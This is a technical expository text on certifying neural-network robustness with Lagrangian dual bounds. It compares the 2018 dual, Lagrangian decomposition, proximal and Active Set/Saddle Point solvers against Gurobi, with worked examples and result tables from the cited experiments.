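In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) took the standard dual of the triangle relaxation, which is a linear program. Each edge of each triangle has a nonnegative multiplier, and equations link the multipliers of neighbouring layers.

Wong and Kolter eliminated the equations by solving them from the output backwards. By the time the calculation reaches an ambiguous ReLU, it has determined whether increasing that neuron's output would raise or lower the network's output. If it would lower the network's output, the worst case is on the upper edge of the triangle, which has slope u/(u − l). If it would raise the network's output, the worst case is on the lower side, and the calculation can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because every such line lies on or below the ReLU. The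 calculation then passes the resulting slope to the previous layer. Wong and Kolter call this a dual network because it resembles the backward pass used in training. Only the slopes α remain to be chosen, and any values between 0 and 1 give a certified bound.

The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.2x with x in [−1, 1], whose minimum is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx leaves (α − 0.2)x, so the bound is −|α − 0.2|. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best slope, so they need only one backward pass. Here their rule gives α = 0.5 and a bound of −0.3, while α = 0.2 would give the exact minimum. On our two-layer network, the pass only uses upper edges, so α has no effect and the bound reaches 0.25 immediately.

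A verifier can search over the slopes, but the problem is no longer convex because slopes from different layers multiply each other. Dvijotham and colleagues give this as a reason for relaxing the original equations instead. Their dual has more variables, but it is concave and the variables can take any real value. De Palma and colleagues point out that a one-pass method amounts to evaluating the Lagrangian relaxation at one choice of multipliers. A verifier can therefore compute a one-pass bound first and start the search from those multipliers.

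### Tightening the intermediate bounds

The bound of 0.25 falls short of the margin only because interval arithmetic put the upper limit of z₃ at 1.5, when its true maximum is 0.5. Interval arithmetic can do far worse on deeper networks. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. One output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, but interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47. They instead use their own dual to compute each layer's limits from those of the earlier layers, and the result for this network was close to the true range.

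Dvijotham and colleagues start from interval arithmetic, then run their interruptible dual method on one neuron at a time, treating each neuron as the network's output.

The run in the previous section already gives an upper bound on z₃. It found a lower bound d on 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so y₁ + y₂ is at most 1.5 − d, and z₃ is at most 1 − d.

| Steps spent on z₃ | Certified value of d | Upper limit of z₃ | Best possible bound on f |
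|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Best multipliers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Even one step on the intermediate limit improves the final bound in a way that no amount of extra work on the final bound could. But a real network has thousands of neurons with two limits each, which makes it hard to choose how to divide the verifier's time. The verifier can immediately compute a first bound on the output from the interval limits and keep it while working on the neurons. If it is stopped during that work, the first bound is still valid.

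### How one wrong limit spreads

In the one-layer network, limits that were too narrow made the final bound false. In a deeper network the error also passes into the limits of later layers.

Suppose a programming error gives z₁ and z₂ an upper limit of 0.25 instead of 1. The verifier then computes that y₁ and y₂ are at most 0.25 and that z₃ is at most 0. It therefore treats the third ReLU as always inactive, replaces it with zero and certifies that f(x) ≥ 1, although f(1) = 0.5. The later arithmetic is correct, and better multipliers can't fix the error. If the network had returned 0.4 − ReLU(z₃), the margin would have been −0.1, but the verifier would have certified a lower bound of 0.4 and so accepted a false requirement.

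Other verifiers have the same weakness. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), α-CROWN, a widely used bound propagation method, computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, which it assumes are valid. Liu and colleagues note that an exact mixed-integer encoding is sound only for neurons that stay within their assumed bounds. So a complete solver can also return a wrong verdict if it starts from a wrong bound.

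### The 2018 experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They wanted to know what share of test images an attacker could get misclassified by changing each pixel by a limited amount. The verifier gives an upper limit, since it counts every image without a proof as vulnerable, and an attack algorithm gives a lower limit. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong label.

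They concentrated on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, because their second theorem had shown that their bounds for ReLU networks would be no tighter than those from the known linear program. The two limits nearly met for changes of up to about 2 pixel units on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared their method with a semidefinite program that Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang had developed for networks with one hidden layer. A semidefinite program optimises over matrices and can capture some interactions between neurons. This one gave a nontrivial result only on the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units.

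A change of 2 pixel units is small. Both Raghunathan's group and Wong and Kolter had obtained useful guarantees on MNIST for changes of about 26 units, but on networks they had trained to be easy to verify. Dvijotham and colleagues wanted a verifier for networks trained in any way. They also reported what they believed were the first nontrivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10. These bounds were for networks trained to resist attacks, and they described the quality of these networks as rather poor.

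Another experiment used the bounds in a larger calculation, to bound how often an attacker could make a network's prediction switch. Each day, the network predicted whether a GitHub repository would reach more than 40 commits within 250 days, and the attacker could alter the input features by up to 3%. For each day, the verifier determined which predictions it could not rule out, and a dynamic program then found the sequence of these predictions with the most switches. Stopping the verifier early is safe here too, because any prediction it has not ruled out counts as possible. The final number can therefore be too high but never too low.

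The image results include only the bounds at the end of the 300 seconds, so they give little indication of the bounds a user would have had after 10 seconds. A second paper from the same year measured bounds against time, using networks trained for the purpose.

### Predicting the multipliers

In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) used the bound during training so that the network would learn to be verifiable. Searching for multipliers for every training image would have taken far too long. They instead trained a second network to predict the multipliers, because similar images probably have similar best multipliers.

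The predictor network classifies the image. The verifier network receives the predictor's neuron values and the correct label, and returns a full set of multipliers. Ordinary code then inserts these multipliers into the dual function to calculate the bound. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce a weighted sum of the classification error and a penalty based on the bound. The verifier network learns to produce multipliers that give tighter bounds, and the predictor learns weights for which tight bounds exist.

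The verifier network doesn't need to be verified, because bad multipliers only loosen the bound, but the code that evaluates the dual function and the intermediate bounds still has to be correct. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues argue that predicting multipliers with a network would not work for Wong and Kolter's dual, because the network's approximate outputs can't satisfy constraints exactly. Their objection holds for the original multipliers but not for the slopes α, which only have to lie between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid on the network's outputs can guarantee.

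They compared three designs:

- The constant design always returns zeros, which is equivalent to interval arithmetic.
- The direct design predicts each layer's multipliers from that layer's values and the label.
- The backward-forward design first passes information from the last layer to the first and then predicts the multipliers on the way back. It imitates dynamic programming, which suits this dual because each term involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers.

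The table gives the verified upper limit on the error rate under attack, computed directly from the predicted multipliers. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and ε is measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| | ε | Constant | Direct | Backward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

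Learned multipliers help, but training against plain interval bounds still gets within 5 percentage points of the best design on every dataset. Each figure comes from a different predictor, trained together with its own verifier network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the multipliers on a fixed network. Salman and colleagues mention later work in which carefully tuned training with interval bounds reached the best verified accuracy of its time, so a network can apparently learn to suit even a crude bound.

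The best versions had a lower verified error than Wong and Kolter's training method, at 4.44% instead of 5.82% on MNIST and 37.56% instead of 40.67% on SVHN. On MNIST, they needed 6 minutes to match a result that had taken Wong and Kolter 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics card. On CIFAR-10, the verified error was 73.33%, and the network misclassified 51.36% of unaltered images, compared with 26.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

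A search can also start from a predicted set of multipliers. On SVHN, the predicted multipliers alone gave a verified error of 41.52%, and full verification of what appears to be the same network (the test error and the error under attack match in both results) lowered it to 37.56%. On MNIST, nearly optimal bounds took 15 milliseconds per image instead of the earlier 300 seconds, mainly because of how the network was trained. Networks trained only against attacks had weaker verified bounds at every time limit. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues could not get a nontrivial bound for convolutional networks trained that way, so they made the comparison on smaller, fully connected ones.

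Tanneau and Van Hentenryck's network, described earlier, is a later example of predicting multipliers outside neural network verification. Within verification, *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses learning for a different decision. It trains a graph neural network to choose how branch and bound should split a problem, and suggests learned starting values for linear programs as future work. Here too, a bad prediction slows verification but does not invalidate the proof. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, finds its multipliers by optimisation, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), and can also tighten intermediate bounds during the optimisation.

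## Lagrangian decomposition against a time-limited commercial solver

The 2018 dual gives every hidden neuron two multipliers, μ for its weighted sum and λ for its activation. A search can find good values for the μ's and still return a loose bound because the λ's are not yet good. In 2020 Bunel and colleagues rearranged the problem to eliminate the λ's, and a year later De Palma and colleagues built the new dual into a complete verifier. Both papers compare the new dual's bounds with those of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, and include runs in which Gurobi had to stop early.

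### Two copies of every layer

Monique Guignard and Siwhan Kim studied Lagrangian decomposition in 1987 as a general way to split an optimisation problem, which is hard when its constraints share variables. The method gives each group of constraints its own copy of the shared variables, adds equations that force the copies to agree, and then relaxes only those equations.

For a neural network, Bunel and colleagues group the constraints by layer. The inputs zₖ of the ReLUs in layer k get two copies. The first, zₖᴬ, is what the weighted sum of the previous layer produces, and the second, zₖᴮ, is what the ReLUs receive. A vector ρₖ puts a price on each difference between them:

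q(ρ) = min [ c·x_K + d + Σₖ ρₖ·(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ) ]

The minimum is over all combinations in which the input x₀ lies in the allowed set, each zₖᴬ equals Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and each neuron's pair (zₖᴮ, xₖ) lies in its triangle. The copies zₖᴬ and zₖᴮ are equal whenever the values come from an actual run of the network, so by weak duality every ρ gives a certified bound.

The minimisation again splits into small parts. For a single ReLU with input z and output y, the terms that remain are ρz − sy. The number s is this neuron's entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, the next layer's prices passed back through the weights, and in the last layer −c takes its place. This is a linear function, so for an ambiguous ReLU the minimum is at one of the triangle's corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

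min(ρl, 0, (ρ − s)u)

The parts for the other ReLUs and for the network's input are as easy to minimise as in the 2018 dual.

We can write q out in full for the two-layer network of the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(z₃) with z₃ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5. With the limits from interval arithmetic,

q(ρ) = 1 + 0.5ρ₃ + min(−0.5ρ₃, 0, 1.5(ρ₃ − 1)) + min(−ρ₁, 0, ρ₁ − ρ₃) + min(−ρ₂, 0, ρ₂ − ρ₃) − |ρ₁ − ρ₂|

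The decomposition has three multipliers here, compared with five in the 2018 dual. At ρ = (0.375, 0.375, 0.75) its bound is 0.25, which is also the best the 2018 dual could reach.

To improve the prices, the simpler of the two solvers takes supergradient steps along the differences between the copies:

new ρₖ = ρₖ + (step size) × (zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ)

### Why the bound is tighter before the end

De Palma and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best value of q is the minimum of the triangle relaxation, the same as for the 2018 dual. The two duals would give equally tight bounds if every search ran to convergence.

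Before convergence, the two duals can give different bounds. For any multipliers (μ, λ) of the 2018 dual, discarding λ and setting ρ = μ gives a bound q(μ) at least as high as the 2018 bound.

We can see why from a single ambiguous ReLU. In the 2018 dual its input and its output are separate variables, and they contribute two separate minima:

min over z of (μz − λReLU(z)) + min over y of (λ − s)y

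Suppose the decomposition's minimum for this neuron occurs at a corner (z, y). Each corner lies on the true ReLU, so y = ReLU(z). If we insert these values into the two expressions above, the λ terms cancel and the sum is μz − sy, which is the decomposition's value. The 2018 dual minimizes over z and y independently, so its value may be lower. For example, z = −1 may make the first part small and y = 1 the second, although ReLU(−1) = 0. The multiplier λ penalizes such mismatches, and when λ = s they no longer lower the minimum, so the two duals give the same bound. The decomposition amounts to fixing λ = s, so its search covers a smaller space that still contains the optimum.

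In our example, if the μ's have their best values (μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.375 and μ₃ = 0.75) but λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5 instead of 0.75, the 2018 bound is −0.25. At the same μ's, q is 0.25, so only q proves the requirement.

The same thing happens during a search. In the table, the searches on both duals start at zero, use a step size of 0.3, and choose the value zero whenever several values give the same minimum. The middle column shows q evaluated at the μ's from the 2018 search.

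| Steps taken | 2018 dual, best so far | q at the 2018 dual's μ's, best so far | Decomposition's own search, best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first step raises the third multiplier to 0.6 in both searches. In the decomposition, the second step changes the first-layer multipliers and the bound becomes positive. In the 2018 dual, the second step changes only the λ's, and the third step changes the μ's. The μ's then equal the decomposition's multipliers, (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), but the λ's are 0.3 instead of 0.6, which lowers the bound from 0.1 to −0.5.

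The theorem compares bounds at the same multipliers. The decomposition may not have a better bound after the same number of seconds, because its steps take longer and its search visits different multipliers, so comparing the methods at equal running time requires an experiment.

### Smaller jumps with the proximal solver

On the one-layer network f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), supergradient steps of size 0.3 repeatedly overshot the best Lagrange multiplier, 0.5, because the minimum switched between corners.

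The second solver, which Bunel and colleagues call proximal, adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement between the copies:

Σₖ ‖zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ‖² / (2ηₖ)

With the penalty, the minimum no longer has to be at a corner. After finding it, the solver adds (zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ)/ηₖ to the Lagrange multipliers, so 1/ηₖ acts as the step size. Equivalently, at each update the solver looks for the multipliers that maximize q minus a term that grows with their distance from the current multipliers.

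In the one-layer network, start from prices of 0.3 with 1/η = 0.3 and x = 0. On the upper edge of the triangle, where y = ½(z + 1), each ReLU now contributes

0.3z − ½(z + 1) + 0.15z²

This is smallest at z = 2/3, so the new multiplier is 0.3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. The bound there is 0.5, which equals the margin. A plain supergradient step from the same point would have overshot to 0.6.

On a large network the penalised problem has no closed-form solution, so the solver uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The algorithm replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best corner for it, and moves part of the way towards that corner. Finding the corner is the same three-point comparison as before, with slightly different coefficients. The solver calculates the best distance to move by minimising a quadratic in one variable, so nobody has to set it by hand. In our example, the solver starts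 at the corner (1, 1), finds that the best corner is now (−1, 0), and moves one sixth of the way there, which gives exactly z = 2/3. The solver updates one layer at a time, so each layer can use its neighbours' new values.

De Palma and colleagues stop the Frank–Wolfe algorithm after two passes over the layers, well before it has found the minimum. Its current value may therefore be too high to be a valid lower bound, as with any unfinished primal search. Their method instead returns q(ρ), which it calculates exactly from the final Lagrange multipliers ρ. The approximate inner solution affects only which multipliers the method reaches.

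The penalty strength η still has to be chosen. In the first experiment below, it rises from 10 to 500 during the run, so the steps get shorter. In the later branch-and-bound experiments, it stays at 100.

### The same time for every method

De Palma and colleagues compared the bounds on CIFAR-10 test images. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained against PGD attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. The verifiers allowed changes of up to 12/255. For each image, the verifiers bounded the differences between the correct class's score and the scores of the nine other classes.

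The experiment bounds these differences from above, so a negative bound would mean that the network gets every allowed image wrong. It therefore doesn't show how many images a method can prove robust. The relevant measure is the gap between each bound and the optimum of the triangle relaxation. The same methods give lower bounds when the sign of the output is reversed.

To compare methods fairly, De Palma and colleagues chose the numbers of iterations so that each method took the same time on average, and did this for three time budgets. Bunel and colleagues, who ran an earlier version of the experiment with two budgets, list the numbers:

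| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 dual, supergradient | 520 | 1,040 |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 370 | 740 |
| Decomposition, proximal | 200 | 400 |

A proximal iteration takes about 2.6 times as long as an iteration on the 2018 dual, and a supergradient iteration on the decomposition takes about 1.4 times as long.

The decomposition gave consistently better bounds than the 2018 dual in fewer steps. Both methods used Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step for each variable, with the same settings. The proximal solver was better still on average, though its results varied more from image to image. Inserting the 2018 μ's into q improved most of the 2018 bounds, so the inequality in the theorem is usually strict. Optimizing q directly worked better in the vast majority of cases. On a second network with ordinary training, tested at 5/255, the decomposition's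 lead was larger. For some properties, the 2018 dual gave rather loose bounds even after 1,040 iterations.

All the iterative methods started from the multipliers of CROWN, a one-pass method. CROWN resembles Wong and Kolter's method but uses a slope of 0 or 1 for the lower side of each triangle, depending on whether −l or u is larger. A few iterations improved the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and longer runs improved the average considerably. But the iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, so on this experiment alone it isn't obvious that they are worth the extra time.

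### Cutting off Gurobi

Gurobi solved the same triangle relaxation. When it ran to the end, it always found the optimum but was by far the slowest method, even though De Palma and colleagues started each of the nine linear programs for an image from the solution of the previous one.

Gurobi then ran with a time limit equal to the time taken by 400 proximal iterations. It used the dual simplex method, which also works with multipliers and so has a valid bound when it stops. But it can only stop between iterations, so it was set to stop after the first iteration that passed the limit.

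The time limit made Gurobi's bounds much worse and hardly shortened its runs. A single dual simplex iteration on a network of this size takes a long time, so Gurobi ran well past the limit and still completed too few iterations to reach a good bound. Both methods are formally anytime, but only the proximal solver gives a nearly optimal bound almost immediately when stopped early.

Some of this difference is due to hardware. Gurobi ran on four processor cores and the other methods on a graphics card (GPU). Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, but argue that being able to use a GPU is a large part of their method's advantage. The method uses the same matrix operations and convolutions as network training, so ordinary deep learning software can run it on hundreds of linear programs at once. A general-purpose solver usually has to treat a convolution as a large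 matrix with mostly redundant entries. The experiment therefore compares two practical ways of solving the problem, and its results can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware.

### Loose bounds inside an exact search

A loose bound is often an intermediate result in branch and bound, which splits the problem by fixing ambiguous ReLUs to be active or inactive. It bounds each subproblem until every bound is positive or it finds a counterexample. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, but they slow the overall search if they take too long to compute.

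De Palma and colleagues tested five bounding methods in the same branch-and-bound verifier, using 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. An earlier group had chosen the size of the allowed changes for each property so that the property was neither trivial nor hopeless for this verifier. Each run was limited to an hour, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds in the averages. The table shows the results for the Wide network, which has 6,244 ReLUs. The time per subproblem is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

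| Bounding method | Average time | Average number of subproblems | Time per subproblem | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass propagation | 3,043 s | 736,415 | 4.1 ms | 84% |
| 2018 dual, supergradient | 639 s | 73,592 | 8.7 ms | 13% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 562 s | 74,274 | 7.6 ms | 12% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 499 s | 80,704 | 6.2 ms | 10% |
| Gurobi, run to the end | 1,237 s | 2,737 | 452 ms | 17% |

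The proximal method solved about 29 times as many subproblems as Gurobi, but each took about one seventy-third of the time, so it was 2.5 times as fast overall. One-pass propagation took only a third less time per subproblem than the proximal method and needed at least nine times as many subproblems. The true number is higher because most of its runs never finished. The time saving was probably small because the verifier also has to update thousands of intermediate bounds after each split, whichever method computes the final bound.

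Another advantage of the iterative methods over one-pass propagation is that they reuse earlier work after a split instead of starting again. They start from the parent problem's multipliers, which are usually close to the best values for the new problem because only one ReLU has changed. They can then improve these multipliers further with 100 proximal iterations, so the work accumulates along each branch of the search.

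The ratio of 29 exaggerates how much looser the proximal bounds are. When a run times out, its number of subproblems reflects only how fast the verifier was working. The proximal method's ten timeouts account for 36,000 of its 49,869 seconds, and so probably for most of its subproblems. The 2020 paper, which used an earlier implementation and a larger set of properties, allows a cleaner comparison. Almost no runs timed out on the 467 properties of the Base network that Gurobi could solve in under 800 seconds, and the proximal method needed an average of 1,378 subproblems to Gurobi's 580. Stopping early therefore multiplied the number of subproblems by about 2.4, but verification still took 74 seconds with the proximal method, compared with 546 with Gurobi.

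The choice of dual mattered less than the decision to stop early. On the Wide network, even the 2018 dual took about half as long as Gurobi, and the proximal solver took 22% less time than the 2018 dual. On the Base network, the smallest of the three, the 2018 dual took 813 seconds and the proximal solver 809, and the decomposition's supergradient solver was slightly faster than both.

Unconverged bounds gave a smaller speedup on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues also tested one network with 16,643 ReLUs and another with 49,411. Replacing Gurobi with the proximal solver reduced the average time from 1,314 to 842 seconds on the first and from 1,461 to 1,249 seconds on the second, where about a third of the properties timed out with either method. Changing the rest of the verifier as well, including how it chooses which ReLU to split, reduced the averages much further, to 211 and 667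 seconds for the full system, BaDNB.

### How many iterations to spend

An anytime method leaves the user to decide when to stop, and branch and bound requires that decision thousands of times. Each iteration improves the bound by less than the one before. Splitting also brings smaller improvements deeper in the search, so at some point tightening the bounds is a better use of time than splitting further.

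To decide when to use longer bounding runs, BaDNB keeps a running average of how much each split has raised the bound, and measures on one test subproblem how much a longer run would raise it. It multiplies the gain from the longer run by the ratio of the shorter running time to the longer one, and switches to longer runs when the result exceeds the average gain from splitting. For example, suppose a split raises the bound by 0.02 on average, and twice as many iterations would raise it by 0.06. Halving 0.06 gives 0.03, which is more than 0.02, so BaDNB switches. On the Wide network, this rule reduced the average time from 230 to 166 seconds.

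The same trade-off applies to intermediate bounds. Recomputing them after every split took 248 seconds on average on the Wide network, with 15,750 subproblems. Computing them once at the start and reusing them raised the number of subproblems to 43,953 but reduced the time to 230 seconds.

Exact optimisation can still be the better choice on other problems. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes a verifier for systems in which software controls physical equipment. The verifier optimises the final linear bound exactly, which greatly reduces the number of subproblems. So far it runs only on CPUs, because linear programming is still done mainly on them, but on some of the hardest instances it is faster than the leading GPU verifiers based on branch and bound.

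## Tighter relaxations with too many constraints to write down

The 2018 dual, the decomposition and Gurobi cannot give a tighter bound than p, the minimum of the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Branch and bound gets past it, but may need tens of thousands of subproblems. Another way is to tighten the relaxation itself.

### A neuron together with its inputs

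The triangle bounds a ReLU's output y using only the weighted sum z that enters it, not the individual inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, illustrate the resulting looseness with the neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs are between 0 and 1. Here z lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the upper edge of the triangle is y ≤ ¼(x₁ + x₂). At x = (1, 0) it allows y = 0.25, although the real output is 0.

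The smallest convex set that contains every true combination of x₁, x₂ and y also satisfies y ≤ ½x₁ and y ≤ ½x₂. The second inequality forces y to be 0 at (1, 0). This can decide a verification problem. Take

f(x) = 0.1 + ½x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

The margin is 0.1. The triangle relaxation reaches its minimum, 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, at (1, 0), so it proves nothing. Adding y ≤ ½x₂ raises the minimum to 0.1.

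The loss grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half are 1 and half are −1, the sum and the output are both 0, but the triangle allows any output up to n/2.

To describe the tighter set in general, Anderson and colleagues use a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The relaxation lets δ take any value in between. Each subset S of the neuron's inputs then gives one constraint:

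y ≤ Σ (j in S) wⱼ(xⱼ − Lⱼ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ (j not in S) wⱼUⱼ)δ

Here Lⱼ is the limit of xⱼ at which wⱼxⱼ is smallest, and Uⱼ is the limit at which it is largest. The inequality holds whether the neuron is active or inactive. If the neuron is active, δ = 1 and the right side is the weighted sum with some terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least y. If the neuron is inactive, y = 0 and the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms wⱼ(xⱼ − Lⱼ).

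For our neuron, the subset containing only x₂ gives y ≤ x₂ − ½δ, and the empty subset gives y ≤ ½δ. Adding the two gives 2y ≤ x₂, the inequality we needed. The empty and full subsets alone recover only the triangle.

A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, so a neuron with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ constraints, but we can find the most violated one in time proportional to n. At a given x and δ, each input adds wⱼ(xⱼ − Lⱼ(1 − δ)) to the right side if it is in S and wⱼUⱼδ if it isn't, so we choose the smaller number for each input. At x = (1, 0) and δ = ½, the first input adds 1 if it is in S and ½ if not, so we leave it out. The second adds 0 if it is in S and ½ if not, so we include it. The resulting constraint requires y ≤ −¼, which y = ¼ violates by ½.

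A solver can therefore start from the triangle relaxation, add the most violated constraints and solve again. Anderson and colleagues report that this made a leading mixed-integer solver 7 times as fast on their smaller problems. On harder problems, a few rounds of adding constraints gave bounds nearly as tight as the solver's in orders of magnitude less time.

The relaxation still treats the network one layer at a time, so it can't certify a margin above 0 in the example by Mao and colleagues, where the actual margin is 1. Constraints that link several neurons can also give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, but they are slow to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore generates them only for a small, heuristically chosen set of neurons.

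### Multipliers for a few constraints

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, wanted a solver for this relaxation that gives a valid bound at every step. The decomposition from the previous section is hard to apply here because each layer's subproblem would become a linear program with exponentially many constraints, and the verifier would have to solve it exactly every time it needed a bound.

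They instead move every constraint into the objective except the lower and upper limits of the individual variables. The Lagrangian is then linear in each variable, so the solver minimizes it by setting each hidden variable to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of that variable's coefficient. For the network's input, the solver again only has to minimize a linear function. Because the constraints are inequalities, the multipliers must be nonnegative, so the solver resets any negative ones to zero after each step.

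For our example the Lagrangian is

L = 0.1 + ½x₂ − y + β₀(y − ½δ) + β₁(y − x₁ − x₂ + 1.5δ) + β₂(y − x₂ + ½δ)

with x₁, x₂ and δ in [0, 1] and y in [0, ½]. (The lower edges of the triangle have multipliers too, but these are zero here.)

| (β₀, β₁, β₂) | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.40 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | −0.15 |
| (0.55, 0.05, 0.4) | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.10 |

The bound in the second row is the best possible with β₂ = 0 and equals the minimum of the triangle relaxation. The bound in the third row proves the requirement, even though its multipliers are not optimal.

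The first of the two solvers, Active Set, keeps multipliers for only a few constraints per neuron and leaves the rest at zero. Weak duality still holds because zero is an admissible multiplier. The solver starts with the triangle's constraints and periodically adds a new one, which it finds by running the linear-time search on the values that minimize the current Lagrangian. Each new multiplier starts at zero, so adding a constraint doesn't immediately change the bound.

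Leaving out constraints limits how tight the bound can get. If Active Set never added the third constraint in our example, no values of β₀ and β₁ could raise the bound above −0.15. But each added constraint increases memory use and the time per iteration. In the experiments, the solver added two constraints per neuron every 450 iterations, up to seven. The choice of constraints mattered a great deal. When De Palma and colleagues picked them at random, the bounds were only marginally better than the triangle relaxation's.

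They also found a weakness in the original formulation, which in effect bounds z by interval arithmetic over the previous layer alone. On a small network with two hidden layers, it gave a bound of −1.286, while the triangle relaxation with better intermediate bounds gave −1.227. Both solvers therefore keep the triangle's constraints, with the best available bounds, and add the other constraints.

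### All the constraints, with capped multipliers

The second solver, Saddle Point, can use any of the constraints without storing a multiplier for each. The multipliers enter the Lagrangian only through a few sums per neuron, so the solver stores those sums instead.

It still has to update the sums without going through exponentially many terms. To do this, it uses a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, this time to move the multipliers towards a corner of the region they may lie in. At that corner, each neuron has at most one nonzero multiplier among its exponentially many β's. This multiplier belongs to the most violated constraint, which the same linear-time search finds. Each step therefore adds at most one term per neuron to the sums, and memory stays proportional to the number of neurons however long the solver runs.

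A region has such corners only if it is bounded, so De Palma and colleagues cap the total of each neuron's multipliers. In our example, the best multipliers add up to 1. With a cap of 0.8, the best choice is β₀ = β₂ = 0.4, and the bound drops from 0.1 to 0, which is too low to prove the property. The cap can't make a bound invalid, because the multipliers are still nonnegative and weak duality holds for all nonnegative multipliers.

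A binary search could find large enough caps, but it might need several complete runs. The solver instead takes its caps from the multipliers of a short preliminary run. Looser caps might eventually give better bounds, but they did worse within the number of iterations tested. The algorithm also updates values for x, y and δ, but it discards them at the end and returns the value of the dual function at the current multipliers. Computing that value takes about as long as one backward pass through the network.

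### Bounds and running times

De Palma and colleagues compared the solvers on 2,567 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with ordinary training and letting each pixel change by up to 1.125/255. (The experiments bound the violation from above, so the signs are reversed.) Gurobi first solved the triangle relaxation, then solved it again with the most violated constraint added for each neuron. After 600 iterations, Active Set produced better bounds on average than Gurobi did with the added constraints, and it took about a twentieth of the time. Runs of 1,050 and 1,650 iterations improved the bounds considerably and were still much faster than Gurobi.

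This time the graphics card explains only part of the difference. On an ordinary processor, Active Set also produced better bounds than Gurobi in less time, and Saddle Point offered a comparable trade-off between speed and tightness.

Active Set did better than Saddle Point in short runs, but the difference shrank in longer ones. On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, the graphics card had enough memory for only one extra constraint per neuron. Active Set's bounds were then looser on average than Gurobi's, while Saddle Point's were much tighter than Gurobi's and took a fraction of the time to compute.

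The benefit of the extra constraints also depends on the network. On an MNIST network trained to be verifiable, adding them to Gurobi's relaxation improved the bounds less. De Palma and colleagues needed 2,500 iterations of Active Set on this network, instead of 600, to get the same relative improvement over Gurobi.

For complete verification, they ran the solvers inside branch and bound on the Base, Wide and Deep networks of the previous section. These are separate runs, so the times can be compared only within the table. Each entry gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

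| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, proximal solver | 884 s, 22% | 568 s, 13% | 281 s, 5% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Switching, Active Set with 100 iterations | 415 s, 7% | 163 s, 3% | 200 s, 2% |
| Switching, Active Set with 600 iterations | 360 s, 6% | 181 s, 3% | 148 s, 1% |
| Switching, Active Set with 1,650 iterations | 463 s, 6% | 286 s, 3% | 251 s, 1% |
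| Gurobi with one added constraint per neuron | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |

On the Wide network, 100 iterations of Active Set took about seven times as long per subproblem as the proximal solver, but the search needed 1,873 subproblems on average instead of 43,752. With Gurobi, it needed only 514, but each took about 1.5 seconds. The best number of iterations differs between networks, and 1,650 iterations were too many on all three.

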